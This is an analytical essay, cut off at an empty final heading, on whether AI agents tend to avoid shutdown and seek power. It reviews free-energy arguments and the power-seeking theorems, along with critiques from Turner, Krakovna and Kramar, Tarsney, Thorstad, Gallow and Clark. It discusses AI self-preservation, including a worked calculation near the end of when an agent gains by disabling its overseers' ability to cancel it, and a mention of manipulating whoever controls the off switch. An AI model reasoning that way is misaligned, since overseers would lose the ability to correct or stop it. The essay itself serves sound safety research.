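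A cup of coffee at room temperature satisfies this equation. Let x be the difference between the coffee's temperature and the room's, and suppose it shrinks at the rate x while small fluctuations of strength Γ disturb it. In the long run, x follows a bell curve with variance Γ. The surprise is x²/(2Γ) plus a constant, its slope is x/Γ, and −Γ times the slope is −x, the rate assumed at the start. The coffee can be said to minimize surprise, but only because a surprising temperature is defined as one the coffee seldom has.

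In this sense, a system's preferred states are the ones where it spends most of its time. If an AI system spent most of its time waiting for requests, its preferred state would be waiting, and if it spent most of its time acquiring money, its preferred state would be acquiring money. The equation can describe either system but gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. When Friston and colleagues discuss building systems, they themselves say that the steady state comes from the priors in a model that someone writes down.

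For each state of the blanket, the last step pairs the average internal state with the probability distribution over external states. The internal state can then be read as encoding a belief about the outside, and its average motion as improving that belief by reducing variational free energy. Most of the technical dispute is about whether this step works.

### The counterexamples

Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, found that papers had defined the Markov blanket in two ways, neither of which implies the other. One definition is based on which states directly influence which others. The other is based on which states are independent in the long run, once the blanket's states are known.

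One of Biehl and colleagues' counterexamples has four variables, one each for the outside, the senses, the actions and the inside. The outside and the inside never influence each other directly. Yet in the system's long-run distribution, they still have a correlation of about 0.15 when the sensory and active variables (the blanket) are known. This can happen because the blanket's earlier states affected both sides, and its present state does not fully reveal what those earlier states were. In a second system, the inside and outside are independent given the blanket, even though they influence each other directly.

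Biehl and colleagues also disproved the free energy lemma, the central result of Friston's 2013 paper. Taken at face value, the lemma says that whenever the blanket conditions hold, the internal states encode a belief whose free energy accounts for the system's motion. Biehl and colleagues constructed systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket but have no such belief. In other systems, a suitable belief exists but can be arbitrarily far from the correct one. This is possible because the motion depends only on the slope of the free energy, F. If the KL divergence between the belief and the correct one is always 5, the slope is the same as if it were 0, so the motion is not evidence that the belief is accurate.

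They criticize the claim that agents that minimize free energy arise by themselves wherever there is a Markov blanket. Their critique does not apply to agents that designers build to do this.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, examined how often the conditions hold. They studied linear systems with weakly connected parts, which are about the simplest systems the principle could apply to. Even in these systems, the conditions held only for a very narrow range of settings. In general, the influences between the system and its surroundings had to be symmetric, as they were between the units of Hopfield's network. Living things rarely have this symmetry with their surroundings; an eye, for example, responds to the sun without affecting it.

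Aguilera and colleagues found a further problem in systems that do meet the conditions. The principle describes the average motion of the outside or the inside for a given state of the blanket, and this average can differ greatly from how the system actually moves. Suppose an outside variable y changes at the rate −y + 2b and a blanket variable b at the rate −y − b, with equal noise in both. Without the noise, both would spiral in to zero. With it, y averages 0.2 over all the moments when b equals 1, and its average rate of change is −0.2 + 2 = 1.8, which points away from zero. Someone who knew only the average motion would predict that y keeps moving away from zero, but it returns.

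### The defenders' replies

Friston and colleagues replied to Biehl's group that some of the observations were correct but none undermined the principle. In their view, it applies only to systems that satisfy both definitions of a blanket, which the early papers did not make explicit. They agree that the gap between a system's implied belief and the correct one can be large, but reply that only changes in the gap matter, though they also agree that nothing guarantees it stays constant. They write that one can always interpret a system settling into a steady state as approximating a kind of approximate inference, but that the principle does not imply the system minimizes variational free energy. Even this interpretation holds only on average, much as neuroscientists average many recordings of a brain to find its typical response to a sound.

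This reply defends the principle by weakening it. Even if a particular AI system's average behavior can be read as inference, that isn't enough to predict that the system will protect itself.

Sakthivadivel (2022) replies to Aguilera and colleagues in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*. He grants that their derivations are largely correct and that the usual version of the principle does not suit certain simple systems. He conjectures that a version based on whole paths rather than single states would restore its explanatory power.

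Work on the path-based version belongs to a field that its developers call Bayesian mechanics, which aims to make the principle rigorous. Although its author had worked with Friston, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* describes the principle, as it stood when that research began, as "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. Later mathematics may well supply those foundations. But a path-based version has to start from the probabilities of a system's paths, which already include what the system tends to do.

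Other defenders say that critics are wrong to ask for a test of the principle itself. They compare it with the principle of stationary action in mechanics, which nobody tests by itself. A physicist first writes down the energies of a particular system, derives its motion and tests that. The philosopher Mel Andrews has argued along these lines that the free energy principle is a modeling method with no empirical content of its own, so no experiment could refute it. This is probably the most defensible view, but it makes the principle useless on its own for predicting goals. Just as a physicist must specify a ball and the forces on it to predict where it will land, a modeler must specify what an AI system prefers before a free energy model of it can make any prediction, and that specification is what should be tested.

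Bruineberg and colleagues think the literature conflates a method with a claim about the world. They call the Markov blankets in a scientist's statistical model "Pearl blankets", and those that are supposed to be real boundaries "Friston blankets". Pearl blankets are well understood, but they belong to the model, as contour lines belong to a map. Using Friston blankets to say where a mind or an organism ends takes philosophical premises beyond the mathematics. Bruineberg and colleagues add that the theory can be hard to criticize because new constructs keep making old objections inapplicable, and they cite a 2020 exchange about the dark room as an example.

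Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept that one should not draw conclusions about real boundaries from a convenient model, but they see the two kinds of blanket as lying on a continuum. That seems reasonable, since a good model is often some evidence about the thing it models. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the model predicts, and the same would be true of a blanket drawn around an AI system.

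### Surprise in language models

Pretraining a language model minimizes surprise, averaged over a large body of text. The standard calculation has no hidden states to infer, so it needs no distribution q over them, and variational free energy equals the surprise.

Pretraining reduces surprise only by changing the model. The text stays the same whatever the model predicts, so training does not reward the model for making text more predictable. An agent that acts to reduce its surprise, by contrast, keeps its expectations and changes what it observes.

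The difference also shows when a trained model writes. Suppose it gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Sampling with these probabilities gives an average surprise of about 0.90, and always choosing the first token would lower this to 0.51. Developers can choose that setting, but it isn't a goal the model has learned. Holtzman and colleagues found in 2019 that programs which search for the most probable continuation tend to produce dull, repetitive text. Ordinary sampling mostly avoids endless repetition, which is the closest equivalent of the dark room for a language model.

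A deployed assistant that acted to reduce its surprise would steer conversations toward replies it could predict. It would avoid asking users open questions because the answers are hard to predict, but an assistant trained to be helpful should ask when a request is unclear. Researchers could look for such steering, but the fact that pretraining minimizes surprise is no reason to expect it.

It is easy to draw a Markov blanket around a deployed model. In the simplest case, the model's computation depends only on its parameters and the text it receives. Once these are known, the user's unspoken thoughts make no difference to the computation, so the blanket condition holds by construction. The steady state is harder to find, because a conversation keeps adding text and then stops. An honest model and a deceptive one have the same blanket if both receive only text.

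Variational free energy does apply exactly to one common way of training assistants. Developers often reward a model for good answers while penalizing it for departing from the pretrained model. They look for the policy π that maximizes

average reward − β KL[π || π₀],

where π₀ is the pretrained policy and β sets the size of the penalty. Dividing by −β turns this into a free energy to be minimized, with E = −ln π₀ − r/β. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀ exp(r/β). If two answers start out equally probable and have rewards of 1 and 0, then with β = 1 the better answer ends up with a probability of about 73 percent. With β = 0.1 it ends up with more than 99.99 percent.

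Here again the preference comes from outside the free energy. If developers swapped the two rewards, the same equation would favor the other answer just as strongly. The equation also gives the ideal policy only for the situations in training. A network that comes close to that policy in training may still have learned a different goal that earned the same reward, like the agent that learned to run to the right instead of finding the coin.

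## What the power-seeking theorems prove

A free energy model needs an agent's preferences before it can predict anything. Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that some predictions are possible without them because of instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running and has resources, so agents with very different goals should take some of the same steps. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized part of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They proved that in certain environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The proof uses symmetry and counting, and no physics.

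### Markov decision processes

The theorems concern Markov decision processes, the standard model of an environment in reinforcement learning. Such a process has finite sets of states and actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state, which depends only on the present state and the action taken. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A reward t steps ahead is worth γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where γ is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total discounted reward.

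In another version of the two-door hallway, a robot that goes through the left door shuts down. The right door leads to a landing with doors to three rooms. The six states are the hallway, the landing, shutdown and the three rooms. Shutdown and the rooms are terminal, meaning that no action leads out of them.

Turner and colleagues describe what a policy does by its visit distribution, the discounted number of times it visits each state. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the robot goes to the first room. It visits the hallway once, for a count of 1, and the landing one step later, for a count of 1/2. It then stays in the room, for a count of 1/4 + 1/8 + …, or 1/2 in total. The policy's value is the sum of each state's count times its reward. With rewards of 0 for the hallway, 0.2 for the landing and 0.8 for the room, the value is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5.

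The robot in the hallway can choose among only four visit distributions, one for each terminal state. The distributions depend on the building's layout, not on the rewards, so we can list an agent's options without knowing its goal.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write the formal version in capitals. Let V*(s, γ) be the discounted total that an optimal policy collects when it starts from state s. Then

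POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in s and E is an average over some probability distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can do nothing about that reward. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the remaining total into an average per step.

In the paper's main example, each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in a terminal state with reward r collects r + γr + γ²r + …, or r/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives r. The average of r is 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2.

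Now suppose the agent can stay where it is, or move to a neighboring state and stay there. An optimal policy picks the better of the two, so POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers. Both numbers are below x with probability x², which gives

∫₀¹ (1 − x²) dx = 2/3.

With n states to choose from, the largest reward averages n/(n + 1). The example also has a state in between, where the agent can stay put but can visit the neighbor only on every other step. That state's POWER is 0.61 when γ is 1/2 and approaches 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

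An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. For the robot, with γ close to 1, POWER is about 4/5 in the hallway, 3/4 on the landing and 1/2 in any terminal state. It falls with every step, even if the robot is heading for the best room. So the theory does not imply that agents accumulate power forever. Turner's informal introduction, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, compares agents to consumers, who gain money to spend it.

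POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions. If shutdown were the only state that ever gave a reward, it would have the highest POWER. The claim that shutdown offers less power than the landing therefore requires a way to compare whole families of goals.

### Swapping rewards

Suppose for now that only the terminal states matter, and that their rewards are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to shutdown and the three rooms, and the set of all 24 versions is called the orbit of the reward function. (In the full theory the orbit also includes exchanges with the hallway and the landing, but these don't change the proportions.) Shutdown has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 versions, and a room has it in the other 18. If each version counts equally, shutdown is best for one goal in four.

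The proof reaches a weaker conclusion, but its method also works in much larger environments, where nobody could list all the versions of a reward function. If a reward function makes shutdown the best terminal state, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room gives a new function that makes the first room best, so the robot should go right. Repeating the swap restores the original function, so two different functions can't produce the same new one. Each version that favors shutdown therefore has its own partner that favors going right, which means that at least as many versions favor going right as favor shutdown.

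The argument does not work in reverse. If the second room is best, swapping the rewards of shutdown and the first room doesn't change that, so the robot still goes right.

A statement favoring one choice over another holds for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, the first choice is strictly better under at least as many members as the second. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote within each orbit that the first choice never loses. Their definition applies to probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single function is a special case.

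A choice can satisfy this definition without being better in more than half of the versions. Suppose the four rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Going right is better in only one of the four versions, the one where shutdown gets the 0. In the other three, shutdown and two of the rooms are equally good, so the robot has no reason to prefer either door. The figure of one goal in four applies only when a single terminal state is best.

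### The theorem and shutdown

The main result, Theorem 6.13, is about agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future. Only an agent's long-run behavior affects this average, so its options are the long-run distributions it can bring about, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. For example, it could stay in one state forever or, if the environment permits, alternate between two.

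Let D and D′ be two sets of these options. The theorem has two conditions:

1. Exchanging the labels of some pairs of states turns D′ into part of D. In other words, D contains a copy of D′.
2. The options in D and D′ share no states with any other option that is uniquely best for some reward function. This ensures that the exchange leaves the competing options alone.

Then for most reward functions, in the sense of the vote, D is at least as likely as D′ to contain an optimal option. If D also has an option outside the copy that is uniquely best for some reward function, then it is false that D′ is at least as likely as D to contain an optimal option for most reward functions.

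Corollary 6.14 applies this to single states. Suppose an agent can be sure of reaching and staying in either of two states, A and B. For most reward functions, ending up somewhere other than A is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in A. If there is a third such state, the reverse is false. The agent may still pass through A, just as a robot that tends not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still cross it. But an agent cannot leave a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter one. Programmers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and in such an environment the corollary implies that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

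The tendency to keep options open can be strong. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* describes a tic-tac-toe position in which the final boards have random rewards instead of a reward for winning. Five of the six available moves end the game at once, and the sixth leaves five possible final boards. If the player cares enough about the future, the sixth move is best for half of all reward functions, and each of the others is best for a tenth. In Pac-Man, a ghost may be waiting on the left while the other directions lead to thousands of long-run options. Staying alive is then best for most reward functions, although few of them resemble the game's usual score.

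How far ahead the agent looks makes a large difference. In the hallway, let F be the reward for shutdown, L the reward for the landing and M the highest reward among the three rooms. Going right is better when

(1 − γ)L + γM > F.

If the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot goes right is the average of the left-hand side, which is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. A robot that cares only about the next step (γ = 0) goes right half the time. The probability is 62.5 percent when γ is 1/2 and approaches 75 percent as γ approaches 1. Turner and colleagues have another result that covers every discount rate, but it requires the two branches of the environment to match step by step, and few environments have branches that do.

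The agent must be able to choose among the places it can go, not just have more of them. Suppose the right door drops the robot into one of two rooms at random. If the three terminal rewards are 1, 0 and 0, going right is better in two of the three ways to assign them, but if they are 1, 1 and 0, shutdown is better in two of the three. The theorem does not apply because a random mixture of two rooms contains no copy of a guaranteed outcome. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness in an environment can make their condition hard to meet.

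The result also depends on treating shutdown as one state. If the robot could leave the hallway furniture in any of nine arrangements before switching itself off, and each arrangement counted as a separate state, there would be nine ways to end in shutdown and only three to end in a room, so the theorem would favor shutdown.

### Goals as microstates

The argument closely resembles the one about coins. A complete assignment of rewards to states corresponds to a microstate, and the choice it makes optimal, left or right, corresponds to a macrostate. Swapping two rewards gives another assignment with equal weight, just as every arrangement of fair coins is equally likely. In the hallway, one choice is optimal under 18 assignments and the other under 6, so the first is more likely to be optimal. Five heads is likelier than ten heads for the same reason, since 252 arrangements of ten coins give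 five heads and only one gives ten.

In both cases the equal weights are an assumption. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that their "most" gives each member of an orbit the same weight, and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, justifies a similar assumption as an expression of ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to think one outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favorite. That is a sensible place to start, but it doesn't show that actual agents are equally likely to favor each outcome.

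The robot moves between the hallway, the landing and the rooms, but nothing in a Markov decision process changes its reward function the way tosses change the arrangement of coins on a tray. A robot whose reward function ranks shutdown highest goes left every time. The theorem therefore doesn't support the idea that AI systems drift toward seeking power. We need to know how a particular robot came to have its goal before we can conclude that it probably avoids shutdown.

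In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) took this further step, writing that since most possible goals conflict with people's, an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". This follows only if the process that produces the agent's goal is roughly as likely to produce one member of an orbit as another. But developers who want a robot to switch itself off in the evening will try to write a reward function that ranks shutdown highest at that hour, rather than one of the 18 versions that favor a room.

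Turner and colleagues themselves say that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor seeking power when their conditions hold, but that designers do not choose arbitrarily, because they usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that designers may still find it hard to avoid the bad members of an orbit. This is plausible for a complicated task, but it is a claim about designers that the theorem does not establish.

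### Other limits of the 2021 theorems

In some environments, seeking POWER is not optimal for most goals. In one of the paper's examples, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going northeast leads to only 2/3, yet north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

A simple layout produces these numbers. The north door opens into a room with a passage to an east room, which leads to a third room. The northeast door leads straight to the east room. The agent can stay in any of the three rooms. Going north keeps all three available, while going northeast gives up the north room. But an agent that knows its goal has no use for options the goal doesn't require, so going north is a detour if the best room is either of the other two, which happens two times in three.

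The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally, which can exaggerate what it is able to do. Some policy has a person buy the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say the person has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give an example with five terminal states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one exact action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ close to 1, the starting state has a POWER of 5/6 for an optimal agent. An agent that has found only the other three terminal states would average 3/4, and one that acts at random would average 1/2. A branch with more POWER in the formal sense can therefore be worse for an agent that is still learning.

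The environments are also finite and fully observed, meaning the agent always sees the complete state. In most real tasks, some of the state is hidden. Turner and colleagues expected the main conclusions to carry over to hidden information and imperfect policies, but had not proved this. Tarsney points out that the agent's goal must also be a sum of separate rewards for each moment. A robot's goal of returning a borrowed key to the drawer it came from does not fit this form unless the state records which drawer that was.

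The theory also does not show that the agent takes power from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense, but write that they do not yet understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that power would help an agent's goals from the claim that the agent will pursue it.

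Turner later sharply criticized applying this work to real systems. In May 2023 he added a note to his informal introduction calling it "practically irrelevant to alignment", though still correct in its narrow technical claims. He objected that it gives an unrealistic picture of reward, because in the theorems the reward function is the agent's goal, and a trained system's goal need not be its reward function.

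### Retargetable decision-makers

A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), removes the assumption of optimality. It considers any procedure that takes in a setting θ and gives a probability for each outcome. The setting can be a reward function or anything else with parts that can be exchanged.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as dying and surviving. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a single exchange turns every setting that makes A more probable than B into one that makes B more probable than A. If so, B is favored for most settings, in the same voting sense as before.

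Suppose n exchanges each turn a setting that favors A into one that favors B, and the new settings are all permissible and all different. Then in every orbit, at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A, because each setting that favors A has n partners that favor B. In the hallway, the reward for shutdown can be exchanged with that of any of the three rooms, so n is 3. The 2021 paper had left open whether many possible exchanges guarantee a stronger tendency than one, and this result shows that they do under these conditions.

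Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the idea with a Pac-Man who can die immediately, reach a cherry or reach an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, the orbit consists of the six ways to assign those values. The table compares five ways of deciding.

| How Pac-Man decides | Versions where fruit is more probable | Versions where death is more probable | Versions where they are equal |
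|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the most valuable outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Takes the least valuable outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks an outcome at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Always dies | 0 | 6 | 0 |

An agent that seeks the worst result survives as often as one that seeks the best. Only the last rule is not retargetable, because exchanging values has no effect on it. The setting need not represent a goal. In another example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to survival, although the agent values nothing.

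Learning procedures can be retargetable too. Turner and Tadepalli consider one that tries five buttons, records the reward for each and then settles on the button with the best record. They show that the procedure is retargetable with n equal to 4 when one particular button is compared with the other four, even if it does not always find the best button.

Turner and Tadepalli's larger example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. They suppose that reward depends only on the screen after 1,000 steps. Far more screens are possible for a player who has left the first room than for one who has stayed, so an agent that maximizes this reward leaves under most reward functions. A weak learning algorithm may not. DQN, a well-known method from 2015, could not learn to leave the room, so no change to the reward could retarget it. Changing the reward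 can retarget an algorithm that explores well enough to find both a key in the first room and a sword in a later one. If the algorithm stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate from such cases that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

The same theorem gives opposite predictions depending on whether rewards are exchanged among actions or among final outcomes. Suppose an agent has five buttons and dies unless it presses "down". If each button has its own reward and the agent presses the one with the highest, four-fifths of the assignments lead to death, provided the rewards all differ. If the rewards belong to final outcomes instead, and survival leaves many outcomes available, most assignments lead to survival. Turner and Tadepalli therefore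 include retargetability over actions alone among the cases where their results are less worrying, along with systems that are not retargetable and systems whose aims match people's interests. They also say they do not see how to apply the theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states.

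## From the power-seeking theorems to trained systems

Suppose a company trains a model to run a warehouse, and someone predicts that the model will resist attempts to switch it off because staying on is optimal for most reward functions. The prediction depends on several claims that the theorems don't supply:

1. Training gives the model a goal that it plans toward, and not just a set of habits.
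2. Training was about as likely to produce this goal as any version of it with the rewards exchanged.
3. Among the outcomes that the model's possible goals tell apart, staying on keeps more within reach than shutting down does.
4. For the model, the benefit of staying on outweighs the costs and risks of resisting.

Anyone who predicts a catastrophe also has to show that the model would take a great deal of power from people. Turner and colleagues left extending their results from optimal policies to learned ones for future work, and made no claim about when large AI systems might begin to seek power.

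### Planning toward a goal

In an online discussion of the theorems, Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, objected to Turner's focus on optimal policies. Finding the optimal policy for anything like the real world would take infinite computation, so Ngo thought its properties revealed little about systems that learn. Ngo compared such a policy to a cheat sheet for a very simple game, which can match a skilled player's moves but takes no skill to use. Ngo also argued that a network that starts from random parameters and trains on a random reward function would probably get stuck early, without forming any goals. Turner replied that it helps to solve a simplified problem before adding the complications of the real one.

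Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that not listening had been "a serious error". But Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about something else, the utility function inside a system that plans. A chess program that searches ahead has such a function because it is built to score the positions it might reach and pick a move that leads to a high score. If a programmer swaps the scores, the program plays for different positions. It is therefore retargetable, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can apply to it even if it plays badly.

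Researchers have to examine a language model to find out whether it contains anything similar. Even if it does, a theorem about all the ways to exchange the scores doesn't show which scores training produces.

### Goals compatible with training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to fill this gap. They assume that training picks at random from all the reward functions for which the agent's behavior in training was optimal. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or do something else, but can't reach any state it visited in training.

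Their proof swaps rewards between states, as the earlier ones did. The rewards of unvisited states have no effect on what was optimal in training, so swapping them always gives another compatible reward function. Suppose one compatible reward function makes shutdown the best choice. The agent collects the reward for shutdown only once, but it can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly by returning to them. If the agent is patient enough, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of one of these states makes shutdown a bad choice. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible reward functions favor avoiding shutdown (leaving ties aside), so nine states are enough for 90 percent.

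Krakovna and Kramar also assume that no reward is negative, which matters a good deal when the agent has few options. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the only alternative to shutdown is one state in which the agent can stay. Staying there forever is worth ten times that state's reward. Shutdown is then best for only 5 percent of goals if rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, but for half of them if rewards are uniform between −1 and 1, because an agent usually gains by shutting down when the state's reward is negative. With three such states to choose from, the agent can usually find one with a positive reward, and the share for the wider range falls to about 13 percent.

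The assumption that every compatible goal is equally likely causes more trouble. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) gives the example of a person who finds somebody's pet albino snake unattended. Most people have never been in this situation, but they would walk away because they have learned not to steal. They could also kill the snake or use it to scare children, but having these options hardly makes them less likely to walk away. Trained networks also apply what they have learned to new cases, whereas in Krakovna and Kramar's model, training doesn't affect the rewards of unvisited states.

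In an earlier argument about exchanging rewards, Thorstad imagines someone who can help an old lady cross the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them make a crime the best outcome. Nobody would conclude that this person had a 75 percent chance of becoming a criminal, because upbringing and experience made most of those assignments very unlikely.

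The coin game, which Krakovna and Kramar use as an example, also counts against the assumption that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" were both compatible with training, but by their definition so was every arbitrary assignment of rewards to positions in the new levels, such as a high reward for standing on the third ledge. These arbitrary goals vastly outnumber the two sensible ones. If training had picked among all of them at random, the agents would have headed for arbitrary places. Instead, they consistently made the same mistake of running to the right.

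Regular generalization can still go wrong. If finishing the task always earned a reward in training and nobody interrupted, a model might learn to finish the task no matter what happens. Thorstad accepts that models may see too few shutdown requests in training and that adding more could make them safer. But this concern is about what the training contained, and counting reward functions doesn't strengthen it.

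### Dreamland

As the furniture example showed, the theorems also depend on how many states count as shutdown. If the one shutdown state and the three rooms are all equally likely to have the highest reward, a patient robot in the two-door hallway chooses shutdown with probability 1/4.

Thorstad proposes replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move freely among its states but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep. If the hallway's Dreamland has twelve states, there are now fifteen end states, and the best one has a 12/15, or 80 percent, chance of being in Dreamland. The reasoning that predicted resistance to shutdown now implies that most robots would choose to enter Dreamland.

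Anyone who accepts this result has to admit that the danger is easy to remove. The natural reply, that a sensible agent would see little difference between counting sheep in one state and counting them in another, undermines the original argument. If the reply is right, the number of states no longer determines what the agent will do, and shutdown looked unattractive only because of that number.

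Defenders can improve on this reply by pointing out that the goals we have reason to worry about mostly concern things in the world, such as how many parcels a warehouse ships, and so give all twelve dream states the same value. If the twelve share one reward, the probability of retiring falls back to 1/4. But the same reasoning applies to the three rooms. If none of them contains a parcel, they also share one reward, and the probability becomes 1/2. The probability therefore depends on how many outcomes the system's goals distinguish. Counting those outcomes requires knowing something about the goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to work without such knowledge.

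### What random goals predict

If we know nothing about an agent's goals and treat them as random, though, Tarsney shows that power predicts behavior in some choices but not in others. When one option allows everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to take it. Survival nearly fits this description, since an agent that stays alive can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing. So does free information, which an agent can always ignore.

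Most real choices involve giving something up. For example, an agent might have to choose between two kinds of influence over four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. The table, adapted from Tarsney's example, gives the probability that the agent ends up with an outcome it likes.

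| Agent | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Likes only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Agents that are easy to please choose options that rule out an outcome, while agents that are hard to please choose options that make one more likely. Our ignorance of which outcomes an agent likes doesn't tell us how easy it is to please. Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible options, by power or anything else, can always predict which of two options a random agent is more likely to choose.

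The prediction is stronger if an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that would make almost any goal easier to achieve. But the agent also has to consider what it might lose. Suppose it rates outcomes from 0 to 1, with a successful bid for power rated 1 and a failed bid rated 0. If it can expect 0.6 by carrying on as before, the bid makes sense only if its chance of success is above 60 percent. If it can expect 0.95, the chance has to be above 95 percent. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence may reveal little about AI systems in a world with many rivals, where nobody can hope for absolute power and the attempt is risky.

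In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also draws an agent's desires at random and finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, or give it more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias toward survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence. In a single decision between any two acts with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one.

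This last result is consistent with the hallway example, where going right is best for three goals in four, because Gallow compares complete courses of action in pairs. Shutdown and the first room, for instance, are equally likely to beat each other. Going right is still more likely to be best because three of the four complete courses begin that way, which is the bias toward having more choices later.

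In decisions about power, the bias toward acts that leave more choices open can conflict with the bias toward acts that leave less to chance. Suppose the left door offers a choice between two certain outcomes and the right door offers a choice among three plans. If each plan also has a certain outcome, and all five outcomes are equally likely to be the best, going right is best 60 percent of the time. Now suppose each plan leads at random to one of a huge number of outcomes. Good and bad outcomes average out, so the three plans all have nearly the same middling value. Going right is then best only when both outcomes on the left are below average, which happens about 25 percent of the time.

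Gallow writes that it is hard to tell which bias will be stronger in a particular decision. An attempt to seize power over a society would open up many later choices, but its results would also be very hard to predict. The bias toward preserving desires is also disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

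### From useful to worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their aims, but few try to become one because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. As Gallow points out, an AI whose only goal is to bring someone milk as soon as possible has no reason to gather resources first, because that would delay the milk.

An agent may also care about other things that gaining power would damage. Thorstad says that money would serve many of a person's goals, but that it doesn't follow that the person would rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught. Most people who would bend a rule for some money wouldn't do it if it seriously harmed others, and hardly anyone wants to rule the world. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would find it acceptable to disempower humanity to achieve their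 goals.

One agent's power also doesn't always come at the expense of another's. They compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza, who would all agree to any toppings one of them suggested. Each friend could get any result, so each has absolute power over the pizza.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, defends the worry without claiming anything about what most goals favor. Suppose that finishing a task is worth 100 to an agent and that there is a 5 percent chance that its overseers will cancel it. Their power to cancel reduces the task's average value to the agent from 100 to 95, whatever the task is, so removing that power would be useful. But suppose that the overseers would notice an attempt to remove it 10 percent of the time, and would then cancel the task for certain. The attempt would give the agent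 90 on average, which is less than the 95 it gets by leaving the overseers alone. If they would notice only 2 percent of the time, the attempt would give it 98. Clark accepts that this kind of argument, which shows the direction of an incentive but not its size, does not predict behavior.

Clark's argument also leaves out agents that expect their overseers to correct their mistakes. Such agents would treat a request to shut down as evidence that they may be making a mistake. Suppose an agent expects to do 10 units of good by continuing, but after the request it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that continuing would instead do 100 units of harm. The expected value of continuing is now 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent does better to stop. Thorstad argues that many agents would reason this way if someone urgently asked them to stop. This reasoning works only if the agent cares about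 the harm that worries the person asking. An agent that cared only about paperclips would ignore the warning unless the harm involved paperclips. Clark adds that even a system that cared about everyone's welfare could have a reason to manipulate the few people who control the off switch, because this need not harm anyone else.

### The defenders' best case

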